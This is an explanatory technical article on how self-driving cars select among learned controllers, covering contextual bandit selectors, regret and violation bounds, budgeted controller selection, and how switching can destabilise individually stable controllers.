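# Safety guarantees when a self-driving system switches between learned controllers

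## Controllers, selector and context: how the system is built

A self-driving car needs a controller, a program that reads sensor data and issues steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. Engineers traditionally wrote these programs by hand, but many research systems now use neural networks that learn to drive from recordings of human drivers or from a simulator. Researchers use the term end-to-end driving when one learned system turns camera images into a planned path or pedal commands.

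Some experimental systems have several learned controllers for the same vehicle, called a controller ensemble, and use one at a time. A selector, which some papers call a monitor or decision module, chooses the controller based on the context, meaning conditions such as weather, light, road type and the distance to other road users.

People make two safety claims about a car that switches between learned controllers, and the two are easy to confuse. One is that the selector picks the safest controller available, and the other is that the car stays safe while control passes from one controller to another. The car can still crash when the selector makes the best choice every time, because even the best controller on board may be poor. Controllers that each drive well alone can also fail during a switch.

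### From sensors to wheels

Cameras, radar and a speed sensor measure the car's surroundings and its speed. A context model uses these measurements to estimate the context, for instance "hard rain, sunset, intersection, vehicle 12 metres ahead", and links that estimate to how safe each controller is under those conditions. The selector uses the result to choose a controller, which computes steering and speed from the same sensor data. If no learned controller seems safe enough, the selector chooses the fallback controller, a simpler program that engineers hope to verify, which might just brake or creep along the lane. The car then moves as its tyres and the road allow, and the loop repeats with new measurements of its position and speed.

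*Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this layout, adding a learned selector to the older Simplex design of one unverified controller and one verified backup. In the paper's simulated city, a context consists of one of 14 weather and time-of-day settings, whether the car is at an intersection, and the distances to the nearest vehicle and pedestrian.

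The selector has only an estimate of the true context. A context error occurs when the two differ, which can happen because the context model misclassified the scene, because the estimate is old, or because the model has no category for the scene.

The system keeps several controllers mostly because networks trained on different data fail in different conditions. A network trained only on clear noon footage may steer badly in a downpour, and one trained only on rainy footage may steer badly in clear weather. Keeping separate controllers is also practical, because a small network for lane following needs only lane-following data, which makes it quicker to train and easier to check.

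A less obvious reason for using several controllers is that a single network trained on mixed data can blend different behaviours, which *GEMINUS* (Wan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) calls mode averaging. A network that minimises the squared distance to recorded trajectories tends towards their mean. If half the recorded drivers passed a parked van on the left and half on the right, the mean trajectory would run into the van.

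### Selecting one output or averaging them

The same problem can recur at runtime if the system blends its controllers' outputs. Blending nonetheless has credible precedents. In 2019, Ramakrishna, Dubey and colleagues, in *Augmenting Learning Components for Safety in Resource Constrained Autonomous Robots*, put two steering controllers on a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car. One was a neural network, and the other was a "safety supervisor" that found the lane markings with classical image processing and steered full left, straight or full right. The supervisor was safer in curves and the network was safer on straights, so neither could serve as the verified backup that Simplex requires.

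When the two steering values differed by more than a threshold, the car instead used a weighted sum of 0.8 times the network's value plus 0.2 times the supervisor's. A second version learned by trial and error to adjust the weights to the shape of the track. The two versions crossed the track boundary 40% and 60% less often, respectively, than the network alone. That is a real improvement on a toy car, but the team tuned the weights on the same track where it counted the violations, and a weighted sum of two unverified controllers comes with no proof of safety.

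Averaging the controllers' outputs tends to cancel small, unrelated errors, but not systematic ones. In simulations by Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, a weighted average of 15 controllers, each specialised in a different context, broke the safety requirement in more than half the runs of a steering task and almost 90% of runs in busier traffic. When all 15 controllers had instead learned from the full mix of conditions, averaging did slightly better in the steering task than selection without a fallback. The argument for selection therefore applies to specialised controllers, which an ensemble of this kind usually contains.

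Switching between networks can itself cause failures. In a small experiment, Aslam, Anpilogov and Rausch (2024), in *Towards Selection and Transition Between Behavior-Based Neural Networks for Automated Driving*, built a selector in the AirSim simulator with four networks, for following a lane, turning left, turning right and crossing a junction. A route planner supplied the next manoeuvre and the distance to it, and the selector switched networks when the car came close enough. With only this information to guide switching, the car failed at a right turn because the lane-following network had brought it there too fast and out of line with the lane, in a state that the turning network had not met in training.

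Three variants finished the route. One slowed the car towards 1 m/s before each turn. Another ran the current and next networks at the same time and blended their outputs as the turn approached. Blending the speeds helped a little, but blending the steering made the car less stable. The third variant combined both methods, took about 25% longer and became unstable at the junction.

Aslam and colleagues ran each variant once on one track, so the ranking of the variants means little. The comparison with the plain switch is more informative, because the same networks completed the course once the speed at the handover was dealt with. Even in the failed run, the selector chose the correct network, giving control to the right-turn network when the route planner requested a right turn.

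Newer systems mostly select, with refinements. GEMINUS has five specialists (merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way, traffic signs) and a "global" network that learned from everything. A router assigns each specialist $i$ a probability $p_i$ and computes how undecided it is:

$$U = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i}{\log N}$$

$U$ ranges from 0, when the router puts all the probability on one specialist, to 1, when the probabilities are equal. The top specialist drives when $U$ is below a threshold, and the global network drives otherwise. Wan and colleagues report success on about 38% of the routes in Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark, which is the best figure in their comparison. But $U$ measures only how evenly the router spreads probability across the specialists, so it can be low even when the router's choice is wrong. The global network is also a learned controller,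 so it is not a fallback controller in the sense used here.

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects controllers separately for steering and speed. During a merge, a driving network can steer while a hand-designed "skill" sets the speed. Before the skill returns control of the speed, the system checks whether the network can continue from the current physical state. In some cases it then gives the network control provisionally and can take it back. A final filter checks the combined command. On version 0.0.3 of Bench2Drive, this raised one driving model's success rate from 75.45% to 92.73%, reducing failures from 54 to 16 over 220 routes. The handover checks address the kind of failure that stopped the car in AirSim, but the success rate doesn't show how much of the gain comes from them.

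### A car, a wet road and an obstacle

The example used throughout is a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle in its lane. Its controllers issue a command every 0.1 s, so the car covers 2 metres between commands. It has two learned controllers, a "dry" one trained on dry roads and a "wet" one trained in rain, and a fallback controller that only brakes. The fallback slows the car at 6 m/s² on a dry road but at most 3 m/s² on a wet one.

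Averaging the controllers' commands looks doubtful. On a wet road, the wet controller might command 3 m/s² of braking while the dry controller, which assumes more grip, commands none yet. The average is 1.5 m/s², half of what the road would allow.

The state is the part of the situation that the car's motion changes from step to step. Two numbers are enough: the distance $d$ to the obstacle and the speed $v$. If the car brakes at a constant rate $a$ through one control period $h = 0.1$ s and does not come to a halt within it, then

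$$d_{t+1} = d_t - h v_t + \tfrac{1}{2} a h^2, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t - a h.$$

The context is whether the road is dry or wet. No command changes it, but it limits how large $a$ can be. In real systems, the context can also include things that commands do affect. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, for example, include the distance to the vehicle ahead, which changes as the car accelerates or brakes.

A safety specification is a precise condition that a run, one drive from start to finish, must satisfy. In the example, $d$ must stay above zero. In the busier of their two simulated settings, Luque-Cerpa and colleagues required that the car never crash and never leave its lane for more than 30 simulation steps. The specification applies to whole runs because the lane condition can't be checked from a single moment.

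The violation probability is the chance that a run breaks the specification, given a controller $c$ and a context $\xi$:

$$p(c, \xi) = \Pr(\text{the run breaks the specification} \mid c, \xi).$$

The randomness comes from whatever $c$ and $\xi$ do not specify, such as the starting distance, glare on the lens or the colour of the obstacle. If the frequency of these conditions changes, $p$ changes too, even with the same controller on the same wet road.

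An invariant set is a set of states that the car never leaves under a given controller once it is inside. For example, a car stopped short of the obstacle with its brake on is in an invariant set. The set of all possible states is also invariant, but it doesn't guarantee safety because it includes collisions. For safety, the set must contain only states that the specification allows. A useful set for the example would also include states in which the car is moving but still has room to stop, and its boundary would differ between wet and dry roads.

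### Three kinds of guarantee

If a controller has an invariant set that contains no collisions, it can be proved that a car starting inside the set will never crash as long as that controller stays in command. The proof requires a model of the vehicle and a limit on the disturbances, including the lowest grip the road will offer. It holds without exception when those assumptions are met. If it assumes enough grip for 6 m/s² and the road allows only 3 m/s², the proof does not apply to the car on that road.

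A bound on the violation probability per run is weaker and often easier to get, since testers can estimate it from many runs without modeling the network's internals. It still allows some crashes, and the chance of at least one grows with the number of runs. At one violation per 10,000 runs, a fleet that makes 10,000 independent runs has about a 63% chance of at least one violation. The bound also holds only for driving that resembles the runs used to estimate it.

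A bound on regret concerns the selector alone. If $\pi(\xi)$ is the controller that the selector picks in context $\xi$, the regret is

$$r(\xi) = p(\pi(\xi), \xi) - \min_{c}\, p(c, \xi),$$

the extra violation probability compared with the best controller on board. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues take the largest value over all contexts. If the dry controller crashes in 40% of wet runs and the wet controller in 30%, a selector that always picks the wet one in the rain has zero regret there and crashes in three runs out of ten. This is no far-fetched case: when their ensemble did not cover the full range of contexts, every method they compared, without the fallback, failed in more than half the runs.

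Rearranged, the formula gives the chosen controller's violation probability as the best controller's plus the regret. A regret bound therefore limits crashes only when combined with a separate bound on the best controller's violation probability. A bound on the chosen controller's violation probability is enough by itself to bound the regret. If that controller violates the specification in at most 1% of runs, the regret cannot exceed 1%.

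Another gap is that the number $p(c, \xi)$ only describes runs in which $c$ is in control from start to finish. It does not cover a run that switches from the dry controller to the wet one, and the AirSim car failed in such a run.

In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on end-to-end driving up to June 2026. They found that most public papers offer empirical safety improvements, such as better benchmark scores, training penalties for collisions or an added emergency brake, but no formal guarantees. They report that formal verification of large driving networks lags far behind benchmarking. Mathematical tools can define safe sets for low-level control, but they are hard to scale to a network that drives from camera images among other road users. Guan, Liu and colleagues expect practical systems to need a separate layer that checks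 the network's proposals while the car is driving.

A similar design may already be in cars close to production. According to Response.jp's *自動運転AI「Alpamayo」を体験、考えて走るAIの実力…GTC 2026* (2026), NVIDIA staff on a 40-minute test ride near San José said that their Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end model and a classical driving stack in parallel. The car's system is driver assistance, with a human still at the wheel, and a ride with a briefing is thin evidence about safety. But the account suggests how much the published literature might miss. Guan and colleagues left out proprietary systems whose makers disclose too little to compare, and they acknowledge that companies may do safety validation that they don't publish.

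## Learning which controller is safest in each context

A selector needs estimates of the violation probabilities $p(c, \xi)$. Engineers could get them by running every controller many times in every context, but with 15 controllers and 700 contexts they would have to test 10,500 pairs. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues instead train a selector on about 1,000 simulated runs, which an algorithm picks a few at a time, and prove a limit on its regret. *Poster Abstract* (Luque Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a three-page summary presented at ICCPS 2026, a conference on cyber-physical systems.

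The method comes from research on multi-armed bandits, problems in which a gambler faces several slot machines and learns about each one only by playing it. In a contextual bandit, the odds also depend on something the gambler can see before choosing. For the car, the controllers are the slot machines, and the result of a play is whether the run broke the safety specification.

### One risk model per controller

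The selector holds a separate logistic regression for each controller. If $\xi$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the context and $\theta_c$ is a list of $d$ weights for controller $c$, the model is

$$p(c, \xi) = \sigma(\theta_c^\top \xi), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. An input of 0 gives 50%, and an input of −4.6 gives about 1%.

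In the example of the car and the obstacle, the context could be $\xi = (1, w)$, where $w$ is 1 on a wet road and 0 on a dry one. As before, the dry controller crashes in 40% of wet runs and the wet controller in 30%. Suppose their crash rates on dry roads are 2% and 5%, respectively. The weights are then about $(-3.89,\ 3.49)$ for the dry controller and $(-2.94,\ 2.10)$ for the wet one. The selector computes both crash probabilities and picks the controller with the lower one, so it uses each controller on the type of road where it was trained.

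A crash rate of 30% is still far too high, so the selector also has a limit $\tau$. If even the lowest estimate exceeds $\tau$, the fallback controller takes over. With $\tau$ at 10%, the fallback would drive on every wet road in the example. A stricter limit prevents more violations, but the fallback also takes over in more runs that a learned controller would have finished safely. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues count these unnecessary takeovers as false positives.

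### Choosing the next test

In each of $T$ training rounds, the learner picks a context and a controller, simulates a run, and records whether the run broke the specification. It then refits the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Each controller first gets one run in a random context to provide a starting estimate.

After that, the learner tests the pair it is least sure about. The measure of uncertainty is

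$$u(c, \xi) = \sqrt{\xi^\top H_c^{-1} \xi}, \qquad H_c = \lambda I + \sum_{s} \hat p_s (1 - \hat p_s)\, \xi_s \xi_s^\top,$$

where the sum covers the past runs of controller $c$, $\xi_s$ is the context of run $s$, and $\hat p_s$ is the violation probability that the model now gives for it. The small term $\lambda I$ makes the matrix invertible while there are few runs. Each new run makes $H_c$ larger in the direction of its context, which lowers the uncertainty about similar contexts. (Luque-Cerpa and colleagues describe high curvature in $H_c$ as a sign of more uncertainty, but their formula uses the inverse, so it means less.)

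The rule is adapted from *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), which used the original to decide which pairs of language-model answers to show to human raters. The paper also proves that picking contexts at random can fail badly. In its construction, all but one of the $N$ contexts give information about the same single weight, while the last context also depends on a second weight. A learner that samples $T$ contexts at random, with $T$ much smaller than $N$, will probably never see the last context, and its fitted weights then lead to the wrong choice there. With 10,000 contexts and 100 samples, this happens with a probability of at least 98%.

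That result is a worst case and applies only when there are far more contexts than runs. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues had 140 contexts in one driving task and 700 in the other, with 1,000 runs for each selector. Random sampling would therefore have reached most contexts, but not most context-controller pairs. In the larger task, 1,000 runs cover fewer than a tenth of the 10,500 pairs, so the selector has to use the logistic formula to estimate the rest.

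The implementation also departs slightly from the theory. Searching every context for the most uncertain pair would take too long, so the program searches a large sample of contexts instead. It refits the selector every 25 runs.

### From accurate estimates to a good choice

Picking the lowest estimate is safe only to the extent that the estimates are right. Suppose every estimate $\hat p(c, \xi)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. Let $\hat c$ be the controller with the lowest estimate and $c^*$ the one that is really safest. Then

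$$p(\hat c, \xi) \le \hat p(\hat c, \xi) + \varepsilon \le \hat p(c^*, \xi) + \varepsilon \le p(c^*, \xi) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The first and last steps follow from the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle step holds because $\hat c$ has the lowest estimate. So the regret is at most $2\varepsilon$.

The wet road example shows that the factor of two can't be avoided in general. The true crash rates are 30% for the wet controller and 40% for the dry one. If the selector overestimates the wet controller's rate by 5 points and underestimates the dry controller's by 5 points, both estimates are 35% and it may pick the dry controller. Its regret is then 10 points, twice the error in each estimate. The same factor appears in general bandit theory. In *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020) call the step from prediction error to regret classical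 and use it to bound regret.

The same accuracy would also bound the probability of a crash. If the selector keeps a learned controller only when its estimated violation probability is at most $\tau$, the true probability is at most $\tau + \varepsilon$. With a 10% limit and a 5-point error, the bound is 15%, regardless of how good the other controllers are. This is arguably more useful for a car than a bound on regret, but the theorem of Luque-Cerpa and colleagues covers only regret, and their selector compares the estimate with the limit without allowing for $\varepsilon$.

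The paper's own proof derives regret from the estimates differently, and it wrongly treats the regret as equal to the estimation error for the safest controller. On the wet road that error is 5 points, while the regret is 10. The final bound still holds because the slope of $\sigma$ is never more than 1/4, so an error of $\eta$ in $\theta_c^\top \xi$ changes the probability by at most $\eta/4$. Doubling this gives a regret of at most $\eta/2$, which is less than the $\eta$ that the proof bounds.

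Das and colleagues avoid the doubling by bounding the error in the difference between the best action's score and the chosen action's score as a single quantity. This suits their data, because a human rater compares two answers to the same prompt. A driving run, however, shows only how one controller performed.

### Why the regret shrinks

Theorem 4.1 of Luque-Cerpa and colleagues states that, if the learner always tests the most uncertain pair, the regret in the worst context after $T$ rounds is of order

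$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(T)^2}{T}} = \frac{\log T}{\sqrt T}.$$

Going from 1,000 rounds to 4,000 lowers this expression from about 0.22 to 0.13. The actual bound multiplies it by a constant.

The proof first joins the weights of all $n$ controllers into one long list $\theta_*$ of $nd$ numbers. It pads each context with zeros, so that the padded context $x$ picks out the weights of a single controller. Let $\theta_t$ be the estimate in round $t$ and $\bar\theta$ the average of the estimates from all rounds. For any padded context,

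$$|x^\top(\theta_* - \bar\theta)| \le \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\theta_* - \theta_t\|_{H_t}\, \|x\|_{H_t^{-1}},$$

where $\|v\|_M$ means $\sqrt{v^\top M v}$. The first factor measures how wrong the weights are, and the second is the uncertainty about $x$.

A lemma from Das and colleagues shows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ for a small $\delta$ chosen in advance, the first factor grows no faster than about $\sqrt{nd \log T}$. The sampling rule limits the second factor. The learner always tests the most uncertain pair, so no other pair is more uncertain than the one it tested. The tested pairs can't stay uncertain for long, because every test adds to $H_t$. The elliptic potential lemma, a standard result, then limits the average uncertainty, which falls like $\sqrt{\log T / T}$. Multiplying the two factors gives $\log T / \sqrt T$.

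The selector in the experiments used the latest estimate instead of the average $\bar\theta$ used in the proof. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues argue that the average quickly approaches the latest estimate when $T$ is large. That is plausible, but the theorem strictly covers only the average.

### What the theorem assumes

The logistic form is probably the assumption most likely to fail. It makes each feature of the context add a fixed amount to $\theta_c^\top \xi$, whatever the other features are. A controller might fail in rain at noon, because of reflections, and at a dry sunset, because of glare, but cope with rain at sunset. With one feature for rain and one for sunset, the formula would make rain at sunset the most dangerous combination. More runs would not fix this, because the estimates would converge to the best logistic fit, which would still be wrong. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues suggest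 using a neural network to compute better features and fitting the logistic model to those. The theorem then holds only if the formula is true for the network's features.

The theorem also assumes a known limit on the size of the weights and of the numbers that describe the context, so the model can never give a violation probability of exactly 0 or 1. This assumption is standard and seems harmless, although the limit affects the size of the bound.

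The regret bound also assumes that the selector knows the true context. If the selector mistakes a wet road for a dry one, its formula gets the wrong input and the bound no longer applies. The controllers must also stay the same. Once a team retrains one of the networks, the runs recorded earlier with that network no longer describe the controller in the car.

Finally, the learner must be able to choose the context of each test. That's easy in a simulator, where a program can set hard rain at sunset, but not on a public road. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues present continual learning from feedback as an advantage of bandit methods, and a deployed car could keep refitting its weights. But the theorem would not cover those updates, because the contexts would depend on the actual weather and not on the learner's choice.

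### Rare failures make the bound loose

The constant in the theorem matters a great deal. Written out, the bound contains the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\, n\, d}{T}}, \qquad \kappa = \max \frac{1}{p(1-p)},$$

where the maximum covers every violation probability $p$ that the model allows. So $\kappa$ is at least $1/(p(1-p))$ for the smallest such $p$, and it grows as failures become rarer.

Rare failures are hard to learn from because nearly every run of a good controller ends without a violation. Each run has weight $p(1-p)$ in $H_c$, where $p$ is the probability of a violation. The weight is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and 0.0099 when $p$ is 1%, so a run at 50% carries about 25 times as much information as a run at 1%. Faury and colleagues give an example from online advertising, where people click on roughly one advert in a thousand, so $\kappa$ is about 1,000.

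For a car, take $p = 0.01$, which makes $\kappa$ at least 101. With 15 controllers and 1,000 rounds, the factor is

$$\sqrt{\frac{101 \times 15 \times d}{1000}} \approx 1.23 \sqrt d.$$

This factor exceeds 1 even when a single number describes the whole context ($d = 1$). Regret can never exceed 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information. Reducing the factor to 0.1 with $d = 1$ would take about 150,000 runs. These figures are calculated from the formula and do not come from the paper. The full bound also contains a constant that Luque-Cerpa and colleagues do not specify, and a small enough value could make the bound informative.

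The theorem is most informative about controllers that are too unsafe to use on the road. If every violation probability lies between 20% and 80%, $\kappa$ is only 6.25 and the factor drops to 0.31.

Other bandit results suggest a better bound may exist. Where failures are rare, $\sigma$ is nearly flat, so even a large error in the weights barely changes the predicted probability. Older proofs do not account for this because they assume the worst slope for learning and the worst slope for regret at once, although the two occur at different points on the curve. Faury and colleagues avoided the problem with an algorithm whose total regret over $T$ rounds is of order $d\sqrt T + \kappa$, up to logarithms, so $\kappa$ no longer multiplies the main term.

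*Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes, 2020) went further, reaching $d\sqrt{T/\kappa}$ in the most favourable cases, where a large $\kappa$ helps, and proved that no algorithm can beat this rate. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi, 2025) extended the analysis to runs with more than two possible outcomes, which might suit a test that distinguishes a crash from a lane departure.

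These bounds add up regret over all rounds of learning, whereas Luque-Cerpa and colleagues want a limit for the worst context once training is over, so none of them can simply replace the bound for the car. Das and colleagues, whose setting is closer, believe that their factor of $\sqrt\kappa$ is unavoidable because they measure regret in raw scores, before $\sigma$ turns the scores into probabilities. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues measure regret in probabilities, so that reason does not apply to their bound, and their $\sqrt\kappa$ may result from how they prove it rather than from the problem itself.

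### Results in the CARLA simulator

Because the bound is so loose, the case for the method rests mainly on experiments. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues tested it on two tasks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

In the steering task, the networks only steer, and the specification includes only the 30-step lane limit. The published simulation script brakes the car whenever an object comes within 6 metres, so this task hardly tests collision avoidance. The second task adds pedestrians and more traffic. Its networks also set the target speed, and a crash counts as a violation.

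A first check used only four controllers, each trained for one context. The share of safe runs rose to roughly 80% within about 200 rounds and then levelled off. The selectors chose the expected controller between 50% and 100% of the time, and they confused hard rain at noon with hard rain at sunset. The two rain controllers performed almost equally well in both contexts, so the confusion did little harm. This is a good reason to measure regret instead of counting how often the selectors choose the expected controller.

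The main comparison used 15 controllers, three trained selectors per task, and 500 test simulations for each method. It covered three settings:

1. Specialised controllers, tested only in the contexts they had learned. The training contexts combined five weather settings with three traffic situations: no car ahead, a car 5 to 10 metres ahead, and a car 20 to 30 metres ahead.
2. The same specialised controllers, tested across all 140 or 700 contexts.
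3. Controllers that had all learned from the full range of contexts.

In the first setting, selection improved the share of safe runs by around 30% compared with a weighted average, even without the fallback. The best results with specialised controllers used the fallback and allowed up to 30% false positives, but the car still broke the specification in about 20% of runs in the steering task and 30% in traffic.

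The second setting was harder for every method. Without the fallback, selection did slightly worse in the steering task than a mixture of experts, a neural network that adjusts each controller's share of the output to the context. The two did equally well in traffic. With the fallback, selection did better than the mixture, even at 5% false positives. The comparison is somewhat uneven because only the selector had a second, safer program to use.

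In the third setting, the mixture of experts did much worse than the other methods in the steering task. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues suspect overfitting or poor tuning, so this result may be only weak evidence against mixtures in general. In traffic, all methods did poorly at first. The team then retrained the controllers on about 150,000 images each instead of 90,000, which improved every method, and selection beat both averaging and the mixture.

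The team also varied the number of controllers in the third setting, using 1, 5 and 15. In the steering task, 15 controllers gave only 3% more safe runs than one. The larger effect was that the fallback took over unnecessarily much less often at the same limit, because the selector had more confidence in its best controller. Some of that confidence may be unwarranted, since the lowest of 15 noisy estimates tends to be below the true value. The reported results do not show how much this contributed.

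In the steering task, testing the most uncertain pairs was not clearly better than random testing. It mattered more in traffic, where a neural-network selector trained on random tests outperformed the logistic selector only when the required confidence was near 55%. At that level, its false-positive rate was about 47%, compared with 0% for the logistic selector.

The logistic selector chooses a controller in 4.51 µs on average, which is easily fast enough for the example, where commands are 0.1 s apart. That time covers multiplying the weights by the context and finding the lowest result, but not working out from camera images whether the road is wet.

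The paper calls the fallback safe but offers no proof. In both tasks, the fallback was based on CARLA's built-in lane follower, with an added rule in traffic to brake for a car or pedestrian close ahead. A real car can't use the simulator's lane follower, so the gains from switching to the fallback may not transfer to the road.

### Whole-run scores and mid-run switches

The largest gap between the theorem and real driving is that a deployed car can switch controllers during a run. In training, one controller drives for all 300 steps of a run, and the learner records one context and one outcome. In deployment, the selector checks the context at every step and can switch controllers whenever the context changes.

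Luque-Cerpa and colleagues start from the right quantity, the violation probability of the complete system, including its selector. They then replace it with the logistic estimate for the single controller the selector picks in context $\xi$. That estimate does not cover runs in which the system switches controllers, so the theorem does not bound the harm a switch can cause.

In the sample run that the paper describes, the selector switched controllers three times. On a wet road at noon, controller 9 drove along a straight with another car about 20 metres ahead. After about 60 steps the car reached an intersection and controller 5 took over. Shortly after the intersection, the other car was no longer in view, and the selector returned briefly to controller 9 before settling on controller 10. The selector's confidence in its choice never fell below 97.8%, but that figure, too, comes from training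 runs without a handover.

In the obstacle example, suppose the dry controller is driving the car at 20 m/s on a dry stretch. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 33 metres to stop, so the controller does not need to brake yet. The road turns wet 50 metres before the obstacle, and the selector immediately detects the change and correctly picks the wet controller. At 3 m/s² the car now needs about 67 metres to stop, so it will hit the obstacle whichever controller is in command. The wet controller's crash rate from this state is 100%, compared with 30% on runs it drove from the beginning, in which it could have slowed down earlier.

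The 500 test simulations allowed switching, so their failure rates include any crashes or lane departures that bad handovers caused. The paper does not compare them with runs in which the selector chose once and kept its choice, so readers cannot tell how many of the failures came from switching. Rapid switching can destabilise a car even if each controller is stable on its own.

*Blending Controllers via Multi-Objective Bandits* (Gohari, Djeumou and colleagues, 2020) presents a bandit algorithm that switches between a cautious controller and a faster, riskier one, rather than averaging them as the title might suggest. At every step, the algorithm receives a reward for progress and a penalty for danger, and it learns to predict both with a linear formula.

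Their measure of success, Pareto regret, penalises the algorithm only for picking a controller that is no better than another on safety or progress and worse on at least one. Their bound on total regret over $T$ steps grows like $\sqrt T \log T$, so the average regret per step goes to zero. This is a weak safety guarantee, because an algorithm that always picked the riskier controller would have no Pareto regret if that controller always made more progress.

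The scores also cover only the next step. On the wet road, another step at full speed adds no penalty until the step in which the car hits the obstacle. Gohari and colleagues warn that careless switching can take a system into a state that the safe controller can't handle and the faster one has never encountered. In their tests on three simulated robot tasks, the combined controller was safer than the fast one and earned more reward than the cautious one. It avoided the worse choice more than half the time, which is better than chance, but it still made many wrong choices.

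### Learning under a cost budget

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues can let the car crash during training because the crashes are simulated. If learning continues on a real system, failures during learning also matter. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) addresses this case by giving the learner a budget.

Before each episode, the learner sees the context and picks one of $K$ controllers, which runs for the whole episode. Afterwards the learner observes a loss, which measures poor performance, and a separate safety cost. It tries to keep the loss low while the expected cost stays within a budget $b$.

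Earlier methods controlled the sum of all deviations from the budget, positive and negative. Cautious episodes could then pay for dangerous ones. Take a budget of one violation per 100 runs and a learner whose true rate alternates between 2% and 0%. Over 1,000 runs the deviations add up to zero, although the learner was over budget half the time. Pandit and colleagues count only the excess:

$$\mathrm{Viol}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(V_t - b,\ 0),$$

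where $V_t$ is the expected cost of the learner's choice in episode $t$. For the alternating learner this comes to $500 \times 0.01 = 5$, and no amount of later caution reduces it.

Their algorithm builds on an existing method called SquareCB. It predicts the loss and the cost of each controller and adds them into a score, loss plus $\mu$ times cost. The controller with the lowest score gets the highest probability. Every other controller $a$ gets the probability

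$$\frac{1}{K + \gamma\,(\text{score}_a - \text{lowest score})},$$

where a larger $\gamma$ means less experimenting. The new part is the choice of $\mu$. If the predicted cost is within the budget, $\mu$ is zero. Otherwise the algorithm searches for the smallest $\mu$ that brings the predicted cost down to the budget, up to a fixed maximum. Older methods adjust $\mu$ according to past overspending and underspending, so savings from earlier episodes can loosen it. Here $\mu$ depends only on the current predictions.

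With high probability, $\mathrm{Viol}(T)$ then grows no faster than $\sqrt{K T R}$, where $R$ is an upper bound on the total squared error of the predictions. When the learner chooses among a finite number of prediction functions, $R$ depends only on the logarithm of that number, so the average excess per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. The regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best policy that respects the budget, has a similar bound divided by a safety margin $\delta$.

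These bounds assume that the learner can represent the true loss and cost functions, much as Luque-Cerpa and colleagues assume that the logistic form is correct. They also assume that the prediction error stays within $R$ and that some policy keeps its expected cost at least $\delta$ below the budget.

In the basic version, the budget applies to the average over contexts, so a single policy could exceed it in rain and compensate in dry weather. A stricter version applies the budget in every context and allows contexts to arrive in any order, which suits weather better, but it needs a policy with margin $\delta$ in every context. Pandit and colleagues expect a known safe fallback controller to meet this requirement.

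Even the strict version does not guarantee that any single episode is safe. The budget limits only the expected cost, so a budget of 1% still permits a crash in one run out of 100. The learner can also exceed the budget while its predictions are poor. And because the formula gives every controller some probability, the learner occasionally runs one that it predicts is dangerous, which is hard to defend for a car in traffic.

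The tests used simulations of a drone and a building rather than cars. In the first, a quadrotor drone had to rise to a height of 1 metre with varying payloads. The learner chose among six controllers, and the budget allowed an average overshoot of 1.75 cm. In the second, the learner chose among eight thermostat schedules, with a budget for thermal discomfort. Across the two tests, the excess over the budget was 6 to 9 times lower than with two earlier methods, and regret was lower or comparable.

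Learning took a long time by the standards of a physical machine. The quadrotor test ran for 200,000 episodes and the building test for 50,000 simulated days, or about 137 years. On the quadrotor, the new method settled within 1,000 episodes, while the older ones needed about 10,000. Pandit and colleagues had to tune $\gamma$ by experiment, because its theoretical value depends on error limits that nobody knows in practice.

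One controller runs each episode from start to finish, so neither the bounds nor the tests involve a handover. A car that worked this way would avoid the gap in Luque-Cerpa and colleagues' theorem, but it would have to keep using the dry controller if rain began partway through a run.

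## How switching can make safe controllers unsafe, and what dwell time repairs

Two controllers can each steer a car back to the centre of its lane and still drive it off the road when a selector alternates between them. The theory of switched systems, which consist of several systems and a rule for switching between them, explains why. A system is stable, roughly, if its state returns to a target, such as the lane centre, after a disturbance. *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) surveyed three problems: stability under every switching sequence, stability under a restricted class of sequences, and the construction of sequences that make a system stable.

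### Two stable systems that diverge together

Take a state $x = (x_1, x_2)$ that changes at the rate $\dot x = A_1 x$ or $\dot x = A_2 x$, depending on which controller is in command, with

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 1 \\ -10 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 10 \\ -1 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Under either matrix alone, the state spirals in towards zero. One turn takes $2\pi/\sqrt{10} \approx 1.99$ s and shrinks the state by about 18%.

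The spiral of $A_1$ is stretched along the $x_2$ axis, and that of $A_2$ along the $x_1$ axis. Starting from $(1, 0)$, a quarter turn under $A_1$ takes about 0.5 s and ends at $(0, -3.01)$, because the stretching multiplies the state by $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ and the damping removes only 5%. If the system then switches to $A_2$, the next quarter turn ends at $(-9.05, 0)$. Switching every quarter turn therefore triples the state each time, and after four switches, or two seconds, it is 82 times its original size.

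The opposite order, with $A_2$ first, shrinks the state to about 30% of its size at every quarter turn. Peet adds in *Lecture 20*, a set of university lecture slides, that well-chosen switching can even stabilise two unstable systems.

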